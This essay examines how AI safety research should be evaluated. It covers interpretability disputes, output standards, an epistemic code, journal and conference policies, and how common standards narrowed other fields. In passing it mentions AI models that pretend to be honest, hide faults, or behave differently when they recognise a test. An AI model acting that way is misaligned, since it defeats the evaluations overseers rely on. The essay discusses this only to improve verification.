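Interpretability researchers argued about these questions in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, try simple methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into meaningful parts, but when the team tested them on detecting harmful requests earlier that year, a much simpler classifier did better. Nanda and colleagues think that researchers without such tests can easily fool themselves about their progress, and that more people in interpretability should adopt the team's approach.

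Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to understand fully how networks work, and compares this to giving a programmer a proper debugger instead of a few printed messages. Two explanations of a model, such as that it is honest or that it is pretending to be, may predict the same behaviour today, and only knowledge of the mechanism would show which is correct. Gao also denies that the ambitious programme has stalled. Researchers keep finding simpler circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task), and they can test whether a circuit really performs its task by removing the rest of the network.

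Neither side's case requires the other to stop work. Nanda and colleagues argued about where additional researchers should go, which is a question about pursuit. By the arithmetic above, they could be right about the next ten people even if Gao's programme deserves the ten it already has. The two sides disagree more deeply about how to judge results. The pragmatists require a method to beat simple alternatives on a useful task, while Gao counts a simple and faithful circuit as progress in itself. Both standards are strict, and a funder who applied either one to all of interpretability would largely decide which programme survives.

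A harsher critic thinks that pragmatism has protected weak work from scrutiny. The forum essay *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI employee who is now enthusiastic about agent foundations, argues that "pragmatic alignment" stopped being clearly distinct from ordinary AI development. The label covers a wider movement than Nanda's team. People in this movement justify projects by their expected consequences and rarely challenge one another's justifications. The critic argues that because the future could go many ways, almost anyone can find a scenario in which their project helps. OpenAI's WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet, counted as alignment research partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. It became a direct forerunner of ChatGPT, which one researcher on the team called "WebGPT minus the Web".

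According to the same essay, theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead chose what to pursue by asking which parts of the problem they would be unable to solve even if it were much easier, and they discouraged people from looking for direct applications. This keeps researchers from justifying a programme with convenient stories about its impact, but it also makes it very hard for an outsider to tell when the programme is failing. The critic concedes that the empirical researchers were right on an important point, because AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamentally new understanding of what intelligence is. On Lakatos's test, that successful prediction counts in their favour. The critic's complaint is that colleagues also treated it as evidence that the empirical researchers' safety work was succeeding, which it does not show.

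## What every programme could be required to produce

People who disagree about which research programmes deserve money might still agree on what every programme has to hand over. An output standard can make four demands:

- that researchers state a claim precisely enough for someone to show that it is wrong
- that they open their evidence to others
- that somebody independent checks the claim
- that the claim matters.

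Work can meet some of these demands and fail others. A company might state precisely that its model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests but release nothing that would let anyone test the figure. A student might publish all the data behind a claim too vague to test. A theorem can be precise, public and thoroughly checked but useful to nobody.

Communities can share the first three demands more easily than the fourth. An engineer who thinks agent foundations is a waste of time can still ask a theorist to list a theorem's assumptions, publish the proof and have another mathematician read it. The theorist can ask the engineer for code, data and a repeat of the experiment by another team. Each can check whether the other has done this without admiring the other's subject. But to decide whether the work matters, they need a view about how advanced AI systems will behave, which is often the source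 of their disagreement. Neel Nanda and Leo Gao could agree that a team has found a real circuit in a neural network and still disagree about whether it was worth a year's work.

Journals are similarly cautious about judging importance. Reviews at the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) focus on technical correctness and a paper's claims. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for research on aligning AI with human values, also considers whether a paper is valuable, but a paper can pass this test if some researchers in the field currently have nothing more useful to read. This allows for readers who disagree about what is valuable.

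AI reviewers also seem to have the most trouble judging importance. Organisers of the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review. According to the Alignment Journal's account, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest gaps in spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance. Better models may improve on this, but this weakness fits the idea that it is easier to write down rules for correctness than for importance.

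Even the first three demands are only partly universal. In Nguyen's summary, the philosopher Elijah Millgram holds that what makes a good argument varies radically between fields, so an expert in one cannot pick out the real experts in another. If he is right, mathematicians and policy researchers can agree that someone independent must check a claim, but each field still has to supply its own checkers and decide what counts as passing.

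### One artifact for each kind of work

The strictest artifact a theory programme could produce is a computer-checked proof. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. A reader who trusts the program can skip the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, and concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

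The limit that one of Byrnes's commenters proved on the size of a collective of AI agents, for example, would have the form

for every x, if A(x) then B(x),

where A(x) stands for the assumptions about a collective and B(x) for the limit on its size. A computer-checked proof would establish that the limit follows from the assumptions. It would leave open whether any real group of AI agents satisfies A, and whether a limit on size makes anyone safer. The statement is also true if nothing at all satisfies A, since it then has no cases to cover. A funder should therefore ask for at least one realistic example that satisfies the assumptions, and for a list of the assumptions most likely to fail in practice. An engineer could judge both without understanding the proof.

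An interpretability programme could reasonably be required to record predictions that another team can test. Suppose a team believes it has found the circuit that a language model uses to refuse requests. The team publishes its code and states in advance how the model's answers will change when someone disables particular parts of the circuit. A second team chooses the requests and runs the test. If the predictions are right 90% of the time, but a crude rule based on the words in the request is right 88% of the time, the explanation has added little. If the crude rule is right only 60% of the time, there is good evidence that the circuit does what the team claimed, for that model and that kind of request. The result would not show that the next model works the same way, or that no other mechanism takes over in unusual cases.

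Evaluators could publish a test report that names the exact model, describes the imagined attacker and how hard the testers tried, and gives another group enough access to repeat the test. If the model completes a dangerous task, that proves it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar requests a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it does not hold if the model can recognise a test and behave differently.

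Governance researchers could produce a draft rule and a test of its wording. For example, a researcher who wants AI companies to report serious incidents could write the rule in language a legislature could pass, then give it to several lawyers and engineers with descriptions of 40 past incidents. If they independently agree on which incidents a company would have to report, the rule is clear enough to apply. The researcher could also record a forecast of how many reports companies will file in the first year. Neither result would show that companies will report honestly or that reports prevent harm. Even if harm falls after the rule takes effect, the rule may not be the cause.

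Some of these artifacts bear much more directly than others on whether a real system is safe, so a funder would learn little from counting how many each programme had produced.

### Navaie's epistemic code

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a much fuller set of requirements. Navaie notes that safety researchers often have to show that something will *not* happen, with little data and possibly while testing a system that hides its faults. A 99.9% success rate is excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% may include the catastrophe. Navaie therefore asks researchers for stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. The requirements are meant to let other people reconstruct and contest a claim, not to certify that a system is safe.

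The code has eight principles. For each one, a reviewer gives a paper 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it meets the requirement, choosing the lower score when in doubt. The averages below combine Navaie's results for the eight papers in a first audit.

| Principle | Main requirement | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Register plans in advance; release data, code and tests, or justify what is missing | 0.63 |
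| 2. Integrity | Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest | 0.00 |
| 3. Proportionate claims | Match the strength of a claim to measurements or proofs | 1.00 |
| 4. Independent verification | Have another team try to replicate or break major safety claims | 0.63 |
| 5. Care of artifacts | Maintain documented versions with permanent identifiers | 0.38 |
| 6. Scepticism | Test claims adversarially and publish the results | 0.50 |
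| 7. Uncertainty | Keep a current list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures | 0.00 |
| 8. Epistemic hygiene, or decision relevance | Separate conjecture from fact; say what decisions the result should inform | 1.00 |

Navaie calls the last principle "epistemic hygiene" in the list of obligations and "decision relevance" in the scoring rubric. These are different requirements, and a reviewer would need to know which one to score. Under either name, the principle at most requires authors to say what their results are good for, and it does not rank results by importance. The code is therefore mostly about the first three demands.

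Researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep material private, such as the details of an attack that others could copy. The code gives them four levels of disclosure:

- L0: they publish everything the law allows.
- L1: they publish the work with sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details removed, and record why.
- L2: they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who can try to replicate or break the result.
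- L3: they announce now what they are holding back and why, and release it once the risk has fallen.

A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer, and usually an outside expert, must approve each restriction. Its members sign their names and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Navaie warns that without such a procedure, researchers could use the danger of information as a pretext for selective secrecy.

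The requirements also get stricter as other people rely more on a claim. Someone doing exploratory work (tier T0) only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Empirical claims that steer research agendas (T1) need an analysis plan, full reporting and a package that lets others replicate the work. If researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk (T2), an independent team should test the claim. The full set of eight principles applies only when a claim helps to justify a deployment or governance decision (T3). This tiering is the most useful part of the code for a pluralist field, because a new programme can pursue speculative ideas as long as it doesn't ask others to rely on them.

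Navaie expects some people to fake compliance and suggests several defences. Funders and journals would check the artifacts of randomly chosen projects, and a lottery would select major claims for independent testing. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files so that nobody could quietly replace them. Navaie also recommends that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. A laboratory that adopted all this alone would take on a burden that its competitors avoided, so Navaie wants journals, funders and regulators to introduce these measures.

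### The evidence for the code

Navaie's argument that the field needs independent checks rests partly on a pilot study of ten papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8%. When a study finds no cases among n papers, the upper end of this kind of interval is

z² / (n + z²),

with z about 1.96, so for ten papers it is 3.84/13.84. Navaie is extending the study to at least 30 papers. If none of 30 cited an independent check, the upper end would fall to about 11%.

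The interval covers only sampling error. One person, Navaie, coded all ten papers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have scored them the same way. A more basic problem is that other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper cannot cite the replication. A paper could report an outside audit or red-team study, so the zero is still informative, but it partly reflects how the pilot looked for checks. It would be better to follow each result for a few years and search for later attempts to reproduce it.

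In the pilot, all four papers on red-teaming or robustness also reported worst-case tests, and none of the other six did. This gives some reason to doubt that the standard is shared. Red-teamers' job is to try to make systems fail, so the measure may partly reflect how closely other researchers' work resembles red-teaming. An interpretability paper that makes no claim about worst cases has less reason to test them.

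For the audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers with the rubric. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 pairs of scores. The two scorers agreed on 83% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between 0 and 2 more heavily than one between neighbouring scores. The scorers agreed far more than the safety researchers in TASTE did, as one would expect when people look for documented practices instead of judging how promising research is.

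However, the figure may overstate the rubric's reliability. On four of the eight principles, every group of papers had the same average score (0 for integrity and uncertainty, 1 for proportionate claims and the eighth principle). Two coders who knew only which principles papers usually fail could therefore agree quite often without being able to tell a well-documented paper from a poorly documented one. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the reported averages were 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups. That summary of the scores is wrong, though the conclusion that outside checks are rare may still hold, because a score of 1 requires only strong internal checks.

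Both samples consist of work on machine learning systems, with no agent foundations or governance research, so they cannot show that the code works across the field. Navaie fairly describes the audit as a demonstration that people can use the rubric, and accepts that nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal asks for less documentation and more judgement. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations, and eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents, and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Victoria Krakovna, help with strategy. The journal opened to submissions from everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The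 Alignment Journal*). Its homepage lists papers under review, including one on how to authorise the actions of AI agents that may be misaligned.

The journal requires papers to be correct, give insight into intelligent systems and be valuable to some researchers now. The significance of a paper's claim must also survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems easily meet this last requirement, as do conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". The journal welcomes experiments that test a general claim, and also seeks rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems.

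The journal's plans for reviewing address mutual opacity more directly than its criteria do. The editors intended to announce submissions publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one. They would also use language models to find reviewers in neighbouring fields, and would normally invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the author. The journal pays reviewers, and an early plan proposed roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. If this works, the editors could find bridging evaluators they would otherwise never have met.

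Each paper published in the Alignment Journal comes with a summary by a reviewer for prospective readers. Under the journal's plans, the summary should describe the paper's strengths, caveats and relation to earlier work, and indicate who is likely to find it worth reading. One of the journal's stated aims is to make the best results understandable to funders and researchers in adjacent fields. A grantmaker could learn much more from such a summary than from acceptance alone. The plans would let authors withdraw a paper if they could not agree with the editors on the summary's wording, so readers might never see some of the harshest summaries. In a trial at a 2025 conference, the organisers found little conflict between reviewers and authors.

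The journal allows authors and reviewers to use AI freely, though they remain responsible for what they submit. The editors are developing software that flags errors an editor can verify before sending a paper out for review. They also expect to give reviewers an AI-written report, but only after the reviewers have filed their own, so that it does not sway their first judgement.

The journal applies one standard to one broad family of work. Of the four artifacts above, the computer-checked theorem would fit best. The editors would decline the interpretability prediction without review unless the paper also made a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and they would decline an evaluation that lacked a theoretical or conceptual advance in the same way. They are unlikely to review governance work at present.

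This is a sensible policy for a small journal. The editors say that their expertise shapes its scope, and its founders think existing venues serve foundational work badly. The policy becomes a problem only if a funder treats publication there as a test of merit for the whole field. A strong evaluation team would fail that test because it does different work. Other communities would need their own venues, which could copy the journal's paid reviews and public summaries more easily than its criteria.

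### Cheap papers and costly checks

An artifact such as a theorem has usually been both useful in itself and evidence that the people who produced it are good at their work. AI mainly weakens its value as evidence.

Suppose a strong theory group has a 60% chance of producing a publishable theorem in a year and a weak group has a 10% chance. A funder who sees a theorem should multiply the odds that the group is strong by 6. If AI raises those chances to 95% and 80%, that multiplier falls to about 1.2. The multiplier for producing no theorem also falls, from 0.44 to 0.25, so a group without one would look worse than before. That could hurt a young programme whose members are still looking for the right definitions, even though producing a theorem would be only weak evidence of a group's quality.

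AI also changes the relative cost of checking research. The organisers of the Alignment Journal estimated that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, and thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 on reviewing each one. Review then adds 1.5% to 6% to the cost of a paper. If AI can produce a plausible paper for $300, the same review costs ten times as much as the paper. In interpretability, an automated journal called Mirror already publishes research that language models conduct and write themselves.

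Computer-checked proofs solve part of this problem, since a machine can check ten thousand of them as reliably as ten. But each proof shows only that a theorem is true, and somebody still has to decide whether the theorem bears on safety. If AI makes it easy to state results precisely, publish them and check them, the fourth demand becomes the main constraint, and communities agree least about that demand.

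Kretschmer argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. Disclosure would help readers judge how much of a paper reflects its authors' own skill, although it depends on authors being honest.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, have gone further. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, they report that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. They worried that such authors would flood the conference and then be unable to answer basic questions about their own talks. The rules for 2027 include the following:

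- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names and post their papers publicly.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, with disclosure of any substantive use.

STOC's committee will put substantial weight on clear writing. The conference's *Call for Papers* asks authors to write the first twelve pages for a broad range of theorists, and warns that the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. In at least one field, then, explanation is part of the output standard.

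The video tests whether a human understands the result, which a proof checker cannot do. The test is not very secure, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and the reviewers cannot interrupt with questions. It may also reward good speakers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, although the organisers explain that the paper is the main object of evaluation. A grantmaker with only a few applicants could do better by asking them in conversation what would follow if an assumption failed.

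The cap did not keep numbers down either. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the new rules. The committee calls the rules experiments, and nobody can yet say whether they improved the papers.

### Does strictness drive out important work?

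Output standards could push researchers toward problems that yield artifacts easily, much as machine learning researchers have chased benchmarks. Suppose a researcher can choose between a safe project, with a 90% chance of producing something worth 1 unit within the grant period, and a difficult one, with a 20% chance of producing something worth 20. The difficult project is worth 4 units on average and the safe one 0.9. But if the funder renews grants only for people who produce a result, the safe project gives the researcher a 90% chance of renewal and the difficult one 20%. A researcher who needs the income may reasonably choose the safe project.

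A standard can reduce this pressure if it accepts well-documented failure. The Alignment Journal welcomes impossibility results, refutations and attempts at formalisation that failed "for an articulable reason". Under such a rule, the researcher on the difficult project could nearly always deliver something, and others would learn which approaches not to repeat. Funders would still have to tell a serious failure from a token attempt, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

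Strict requirements also burden some groups more than others. A company can assign an engineer to documentation, while a lone theorist has to take time away from research. Navaie recognises that the code could entrench well-resourced organisations and proposes paid replication, shared tools and free computing time. Without such help, a uniform standard would probably make the field less diverse.

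Nguyen raises a deeper objection in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He begins with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency push people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the effect can be worse when experts are honest, because having to justify themselves to people without their training may lead them to act only on reasons those people can understand. They then stop using the expertise that made them useful.

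A theorist might abandon one definition of an agent because long experience suggests it won't be productive. If a grantmaker asks why, the theorist could invent a justification based on near-term applications, which is the deception O'Neill describes. Or the theorist could, in all sincerity, switch to a definition whose advantages are easy to explain, and do worse research as a result. The grantmaker would find this very hard to detect, because the theorist would seem to be explaining their work more clearly.

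Nguyen accepts some oversight. He told the Prindle Institute that he is concerned about requiring experts to justify themselves to the general public, which often happens because people suspect waste or corruption. In its notice for a talk by Nguyen, the University of Toronto's SRI summarises his view as being that trust and transparency are both necessary but remain in tension, so people have to compromise.

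The objection is much stronger against demands for reasons than against demands for results. A theorist can submit a proof to a checker without explaining why the problem seemed promising. An expert can also give sensitive or technical material to qualified reviewers, as at Navaie's level L2, instead of simplifying it for everybody. But when research communities are opaque to one another, a reviewer from the next community may know little more about the work than the public does. The danger is greatest when researchers have to prove to such a reviewer that their work matters, so there is good reason to apply the first three demands widely and leave more of the fourth to people who know the subject, even though they may overrate it.

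### Should theorists explain themselves better?

Two commenters on Byrnes's essay argued about whether agent foundations is ready for such demands. One, a newcomer, had believed for six months that the way into alignment was to become a good machine learning engineer and join a company like Anthropic, and found other views only by deliberately searching for them. The newcomer wanted theorists to put serious effort into accessible explanations, which might also weaken the loop in which easily understood work attracts the most funding.

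The other, the theorist who wanted to leave agent foundations unsettled for now, agreed that explanations help but thought that much strange theoretical work is hard to explain. The theorist guessed that at least half of the community would reject any general account of the subject, and would rather persuade funders to learn more philosophy of science and diversify their funding. The theorist compared better explanations to personal frugality as a response to climate change, which is worthwhile but much less effective than changing how industry works.

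The newcomer replied that slightly more agreement and slightly better focus would be enough. By the end the two had moved closer and disagreed mostly about timing, because the theorist still thought clear explanations have to wait for deep understanding.

This is probably true of the central ideas. But a theorist who is still confused about them can write down most of what the newcomer asked for: background assumptions, open questions, disagreements within the group, reasons for rejecting other approaches, and a reading list. This is close to what Navaie asks of exploratory work. If half of the field would reject the resulting document, they could publish their own version, and a funder who compared the two would at least learn what the theorists disagree about.

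## What common standards did to other fields

Anyone who wants AI safety to be strict about artifacts and pluralist about programmes has to assume that a field can specify what each programme must produce without deciding which programmes survive. Political science, machine learning and British economics have tried to hold rival groups to a common standard. Two of the three fields became much narrower afterwards.

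### Openness rules in political science

Some political scientists run statistics on election results, while others do qualitative work, such as interviewing former rebels or spending a year in one village. Arthur Lupia, Colin Elman and others promoted an initiative called Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT), which aimed to let readers check the evidence behind published claims. In 2014 a group of journal editors turned its principles into a joint statement, later printed as *Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT)* (2015). They promised that by 15 January 2016 they would require authors to put the data they cited in a trusted digital repository, with exceptions for restricted material such as classified documents. The editors took no position on whether statistics are better than fieldwork, so in principle researchers remained free to choose their research programme.

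Researchers who used statistics mostly accepted the rule, but many qualitative researchers did not. In November 2015, opponents sent a *Petition to Delay DA-RT Implementation* (2015) to the 27 editors who had signed the statement. Its 1,173 signatories included ten former presidents of the American Political Science Association.

The editors responded differently. William Jacoby, who edited the *American Journal of Political Science*, told Inside Higher Ed that there was no reason to delay principles that applied easily to much, and probably most, of the discipline's research. Every author had cooperated with his journal's strict checks since they began that March. The *American Political Science Review*'s editors had already conceded in their *Notes from the Editors* (2015) that "one size does not fit all". Inside Higher Ed reported that the association's president and president-elect accepted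 that journals and subgroups might take different approaches.

Qualitative researchers in the association then organised the Qualitative Transparency Deliberations, the closest thing to a trial of standards written community by community. *The qualitative transparency deliberations* (Jacobs, Büthe and colleagues, 2021) describes how thirteen working groups, most devoted to one method, kind of evidence or research setting, gathered more than 500 comments online, published draft reports and revised them. Opponents of the original rule took part. Lisa Wedeen and Elisabeth Wood, whom the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2016) lists among the founders of a website critical of DA-RT, each co-wrote a working group's report.

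The groups gave different advice about sharing data. Researchers who code the content of texts wanted authors to share their sources unless ethics, confidentiality or the law prevented it. Ethnographers opposed sharing raw material. They argued that field notes are already an interpretation and leave out most of what the researcher absorbed, so a reader with the notes would still lack the evidence. Others worried about their interviewees, because the date of a conversation or a turn of phrase can identify a speaker to a government that watches closely. In their report on research with human participants, Shesterinina, Pollack and Arriola (2018) thought that protecting those people could limit even what researchers reveal about how they collected the evidence.

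Jacobs and colleagues conclude that no single "meta-standard" of transparency can work across all qualitative research, but most groups agreed that authors should explain how they obtained their evidence, how they analysed it and how they handled risks to participants. Only two groups set out firm rules, one for research ethics and the other for qualitative comparative analysis, a method that uses formal logic to find which combinations of conditions lead to an outcome. Precise rules are presumably easier to write for one well-defined procedure than for an approach such as ethnography, which covers many ways of working.

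The organisers did not set out to write rules for journals, and the deliberations produced none. Jacobs and colleagues offer the reports as a resource for editors and funders but give no evidence that any journal adopted them. The original statement had 27 signatory journals in November 2015 and the same number in March 2019. An editor could use the shared expectations to check whether an ethnographer and a historian had both explained how they got their evidence. But the reports would not help the editor decide which of the two scholars had learned more about politics, and the groups did not try to settle that.

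Some researchers also rejected the shared vocabulary. The group on philosophical assumptions split and wrote separate reports, because some members thought "transparency" presupposed facts that exist independently of the observer. Those members did not want an exemption either, since an exemption would mark their methods as unable to meet the discipline's standards. This is a serious objection to making one community's idea of documentation the norm and letting others apply for exceptions.

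The working groups expected a strict rule to change what people studied. Anonymising and translating interviews takes much longer than uploading a spreadsheet, and the burden would be heaviest for junior researchers and those who work in violent or repressive places. A documentation standard could plausibly favour some programmes in this way, but this is only a prediction. Jacobs and colleagues do not count qualitative articles before and after 2016, and many researchers already thought qualitative work was declining in leading journals. Some signatories had also changed nothing. The editors of *Political Analysis*, for example, explained in an *Editors' Note* that their policy already met the statement's goals when they signed it.

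### Benchmarks in machine learning

AI research in its first decades was much like the field that Byrnes's commenter feared. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) tells the history of AI research using 45 interviews, archives and a count of 90,000 papers. The founders disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy wanted machines that reasoned by formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks modelled on the brain. McCarthy later regretted that they "tend to have these separate empires" and did not talk to one another enough.

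Their main funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. By the 1980s its managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work. The grantees had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass one another in front of the managers, who instead watched for "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". When the promised machines did not appear, the funding stopped.

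In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not seen before, and the program that got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. A shared test with a fixed task, dataset and scoring method is called a benchmark. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won easily.

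This was a success for strict standards. Linguists had dismissed the winning method as "dumb engineering", but a funder who could not follow their arguments learned from the contest that it worked better. The contest also let researchers disagree about the nature of intelligence, as long as their programs transcribed the words.

Benchmarks did not immediately reduce the field to one approach either. For about 25 years several families of methods competed, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks, and each was popular for a time. According to Koch and Peterson, this was partly because researchers valued more than accuracy. The first editor of the field's main journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as scores. Researchers also drew learning curves, which show how much data a method needs to reach a given accuracy, so a method could be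 recognized for learning from few examples. Data and computing power were scarce enough that no family could gain a large lead.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than its competitors'. Its design was close to a 1989 network's, but graphics chips allowed its makers to train a far larger version on over a million labelled pictures. Papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) multiplied from 2013. Research on the other methods stayed roughly level, so its share of the rapidly growing field fell sharply.

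Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture and think benchmarks encouraged it. If researchers must set a record to publish in the best places, their safest plan is to slightly improve the method that already holds it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, adds that the tests suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. But Koch and Peterson also blame the cost of data and computing, which moved power to a few large companies with little reason to explore other methods. Benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because the field also used them in the 1990s, when those other conditions were absent, and no monoculture formed.

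Benchmarks can also help an unfashionable approach, which complicates the case against them. Neural networks were out of favor in the early 2000s, and a public contest let their supporters win without first persuading their colleagues. A new outsider would find this much harder, because the current record holders have spent vast sums on training.

Narrowing was not necessarily a mistake. Kitcher's arithmetic shows that concentrating on one programme can be the best policy if it is far ahead and still gains from more people and money. Koch and Peterson grant that the monoculture brought the field closer to its old aim of general AI. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is more enthusiastic about benchmarks: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." But narrowing also made the field lose interest in other virtues, such as being able to explain what a model does. The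 benchmarks did not penalise models for being hard to explain, and interpretability researchers are now working on that problem.

At a conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that abandoning methods that work for ones with a theory behind them is like looking for your keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. His comparison also applies to benchmarks, which draw researchers to problems that already have a test.

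### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A benchmark is useful as a standard only if its score reflects the ability people care about, a property researchers call construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often had this problem because qualities such as "harmlessness" have no agreed definition.

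The scores were often less informative than they looked. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model scores 83% on a 200-question test and another scores 80%. Unless the two tend to fail on the same questions, the margin of error on the gap is about eight points, so the lead could easily be luck. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses convenient numbers, so a model's score does not predict how it will handle large ones.

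These figures measure how carefully people designed and reported their benchmarks, not how many benchmarks are invalid, and 53% of the papers offered some evidence of validity. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often, with an average kappa of 0.52 on the 46 papers that two of them read.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a more direct check. Different tests of the same ability should give similar rankings, and they should agree with one another more than they agree with tests of other abilities. In the simplest version, each score is

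score = λ × ability + error,

where λ measures how closely the test tracks the ability. If two mathematics tests each have a λ of 0.8, and everything is on a standard scale with unrelated errors, their scores should have a correlation of 0.64. A safety benchmark whose scores rose in step with every measure of general ability would fail the second part of the check, however many people used it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on what machine learning should reward, proposes judging researchers by their ideas and by experiments designed to test them, instead of by record results or intricate theorems. It points out that the choice of test set can decide which method appears better. The criticism is fair, but somebody would have to judge the ideas. DARPA turned to contests because its managers could not do that, and a grantmaker facing several opaque communities would have the same difficulty.

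### Research assessment in British economics

British universities used to receive government research money according to how many students they had. In 1986 the government's funding body began using panels of academics to grade departments on the quality of their research. From 1992 these grades determined over 90% of the research money that the body and its successors distributed. The grading was called the Research Assessment Exercise until 2008, and the Research Excellence Framework in 2014.

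In the UK's research assessment exercise, a panel graded economics departments on their publications. Each researcher could submit up to four, and the panel could not read everything closely. According to Lee, Pham and Gu (2012), in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, departments therefore used the Diamond List, 27 well-known journals that published mainstream economics, as a guide to what the panel would like, although nobody had told economists which theory to use. In 2008 the correlation between a department's share of articles in those journals and its grade was 0.88.

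Lee and colleagues follow what happened to heterodox economists, meaning those who reject mainstream theory, such as post-Keynesians:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that submitted work to the economics panel | 46 (1992) | 28 (2008) |
| Share of submissions from Diamond List journals | 18% (1992) | 39% (2008) |
| Share of submissions that were heterodox | 3.2% (1992) | 1% (2008) |
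| Departments that named heterodox or Islamic economics as a research area | 6 (2001) | 0 (2008) |

Between 1996 and 2012 the number of heterodox economists in the graded departments fell by 70%, while their number outside economics departments, in business schools for instance, rose by almost 240%. The programmes survived to some extent by moving, but lost much of their influence over who trained as an economist. Economists could still judge the work of those who moved, because the business panel passed them about 11% of its submissions.

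The choice of assessors seems to have mattered a great deal. Most nominations came through the Royal Economic Society, and Lee and colleagues count 28 of the 30 economists who served on the panels from 1992 to 2008 as mainstream. Heterodox economists nominated several of their own for 2014, but none got a place. When asked, the funding body said that diversity on the panel would "not specifically include paradigmatic diversity".

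These numbers are consistent with the claim that research assessment drove heterodox economists out, but they do not prove it. Heterodox work was already rare in 1992, and the study has no comparison with a country that lacked such an exercise. Lee was a heterodox economist himself, and the paper likens the treatment of his colleagues to cultural genocide. Such an extreme comparison is a good reason to trust the paper's counts more than its account of people's motives.

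Mainstream economists replied that the excluded work was not very good. Lee and colleagues report that some respondents to a 1994 survey called it inferior, and that Richard Portes, secretary-general of the Royal Economic Society, wrote in 2008 of the "mediocrity of heterodox economists". Lee and colleagues oppose this view, so the quotations they chose may not do it justice, but it is a serious possibility. If heterodox research was weaker, a competent panel should have graded it lower, and departments would have been right to hire other people.

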